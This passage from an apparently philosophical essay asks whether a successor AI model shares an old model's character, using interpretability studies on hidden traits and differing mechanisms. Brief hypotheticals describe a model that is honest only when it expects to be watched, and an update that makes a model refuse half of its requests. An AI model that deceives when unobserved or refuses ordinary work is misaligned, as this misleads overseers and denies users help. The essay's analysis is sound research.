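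Some philosophers doubt that there is any character to preserve. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) discusses Jonathan Birch's view that the characters people talk to in these conversations are projections in the user's mind. Birch points out that several models may help produce one character in a single conversation. This is a serious problem for the claim that the character has a mind, but a weaker one for the claim that a system has stable dispositions, because a company can still measure how often the whole system refuses a request, however many models are involved.

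A defender of dispositions can also accept that a character needs a mechanism and reply that every model has one, since something must produce its replies. An ordinary successor could not look up a stored answer to every possible request. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 fragments, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any successor that can answer all of them must have a more compact way of working out its replies.

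The requirement that a character trait have its basis in whatever has the trait is almost trivial, but it does rule out some cases. Suppose the "successor" were a small program that secretly forwarded every request to the old model and passed back the reply. The combined system would behave like the old model, but the small program would not be patient, just as the man whose muscles obey someone else's radio signals is not generous. A real successor meets the requirement with its own weights, even if they work differently from the old model's.

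### What a shared mechanism adds

A supporter of the mechanistic criterion can answer that the company has tested only some situations. If the two models produce their replies in the same way, that is a reason to expect them to agree in new situations too. Otherwise, their agreement so far may be an accident of which situations the company tested.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, showed how this can happen. They trained 270 small networks to judge strings of brackets. Two rules gave the right answer for every training string:

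- Equal count: the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- Nesting: in addition, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

The string "(())" passes both rules and "(()" fails both, so neither shows which rule a network has learned. All the networks classified at least 99 per cent of the familiar kind of strings correctly. The researchers then tested them on strings such as ")(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is wrongly nested. Some networks rejected these strings, others accepted them, and a few classified them by the first bracket alone.

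The researchers could often use a network's activity on familiar strings to predict which rule it would follow. Networks with components that tracked violations of nesting usually followed the nesting rule. Disabling one type of these components made networks worse at the rule, but disabling the other type made them better. The second type was therefore a sign that a network would follow the rule, even though it made the network worse at it.

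Other work supports the general point. *From inverse problems to neural operators* (2026) describes networks that fit the same training data equally well but make different predictions outside it, depending on their random starting weights. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) finds that, across five tasks, internal features that help cause a model's answers predict its correctness in new conditions better than non-causal features do.

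So the company should look inside both models before it relies on the successor. Two networks that would judge ")(" differently already have different dispositions, even if nobody ever shows them that string, and a dispositional criterion that covers such strings counts them as different. Looking inside gives researchers evidence for applying that criterion, just as a tree's rings are excellent evidence of its age even though being old does not consist in having rings.

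Internal evidence is especially useful when a disposition rarely shows. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), researchers passed a trait through ten generations of models, starting with three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When they removed the standard opening instructions, the tenth generation's replies showed no sign of the trait, but its activations still did. Testing only those replies would have missed a disposition that appeared when the instructions were restored.

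A successor that matched the old model in every relevant situation would be a harder case. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives a simple example with two networks, one with four units in a loop and the other a chain in which signals only move forward. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output after a fixed delay, the networks respond identically, so no number of these trials can distinguish them. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 on which network it is after about 17 trials. The networks differ in how integrated their parts are, which some researchers think matters for consciousness. If they are right, Schwitzgebel might count this as a difference in character too. But knowing about it doesn't improve predictions of the output in those trials, so prediction gives no reason to count it.

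### Whether further training counts as a situation

Developers often keep training a model after its release, and two models that behave identically may respond differently to the same training. A tiny example shows why. Suppose each model multiplies its input x by two weights:

y = a × b × x

The old model has a = 2 and b = 3, and the successor has a = 1 and b = 6. Both compute y = 6x, so they give the same output for every input. A developer then trains both to answer 7 when x is 1. The standard method changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the other weight. With a step size of 0.01, the old model's weights become 2.03 and 3.02, and the successor's become 1.06 and 6.01. For an input of 1, the old model now gives 6.13 and the successor gives 6.37.

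The same thing could happen with caution or honesty. An update that made the old model slightly more cautious might make its successor refuse half of its requests. The case of Ellen and Marta raised the same problem, since they would act alike until they took a drug. But people rarely take such a drug, whereas models routinely go through further training.

As with the drug, the two models had the same dispositions before the update if further training counts as changing the models themselves, but not if it counts as another situation. Counting it as a situation makes the dispositional criterion much stricter. As more interventions count as situations, more of a model's internal workings affect whether it meets the criterion, and the two criteria disagree less.

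### The same organisation at some level

A middle position requires the two models to have the same functional organisation, which means that one can match their internal states so that matching states have the same causes and effects. For example, each model might have a state that becomes stronger when a request looks dangerous and makes a refusal more likely. The two states could have the same function even if they involved different numbers of units in different layers.

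This allows for differences in machinery without ignoring the machinery completely. It also fits the idea that character includes the reasons for a person's actions. Suppose two models never lie, one because it gives weight to the truth and the other because it predicts that someone would notice. They have different internal states, and most people would call only the first one honest. A defender of dispositions can reply that the second model would lie if it predicted that nobody would notice, so the models differ in what they would do. That reply works here, but only because the different reasons would lead to different behaviour in some possible situation.

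Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also ask whether language models have both internal representations and dispositions to act. But they ask this to find out whether a model has beliefs and desires at all, so an answer would not determine how similar two models must be to share a character.

The difficulty is choosing how finely to describe the organisation. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes, the steps by which it does so, and the physical parts that carry out the steps. Applied to the successor, similar distinctions give different answers:

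| What has to match | Does the successor pass? |
|---|---|
| Responses in all relevant situations | Yes, if the training worked perfectly |
| Broad internal states, such as an estimate of danger, and their effects | Perhaps, but someone would have to check |
| The individual steps of the computation | No, if it reaches its replies by different steps |
| The exact weights | No, only a copy would |

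The first row is the dispositional criterion, and the last excludes even a lightly updated version of the same model. No row between them is an obvious place to stop. Even for very simple components, researchers have to choose what to compare. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compares parts that attend to the previous word fragment across language models with different sizes or random starting points. It treats having the same function as the minimum for saying that two parts do the same thing, but also compares when they appear during training, which can differ even if their function is the same.

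One answer is to choose the level according to what one needs to predict. Someone who uses the successor to draft letters needs to know only that its replies will stay familiar. The company's engineers need to know how it will respond to further training, so they have to compare broad internal states and perhaps individual steps. This is sensible practical advice, but it doesn't show that character really consists of any one level. Research on human traits doesn't show this either, because psychologists haven't established which level of organisation, if any, all extraverts share.
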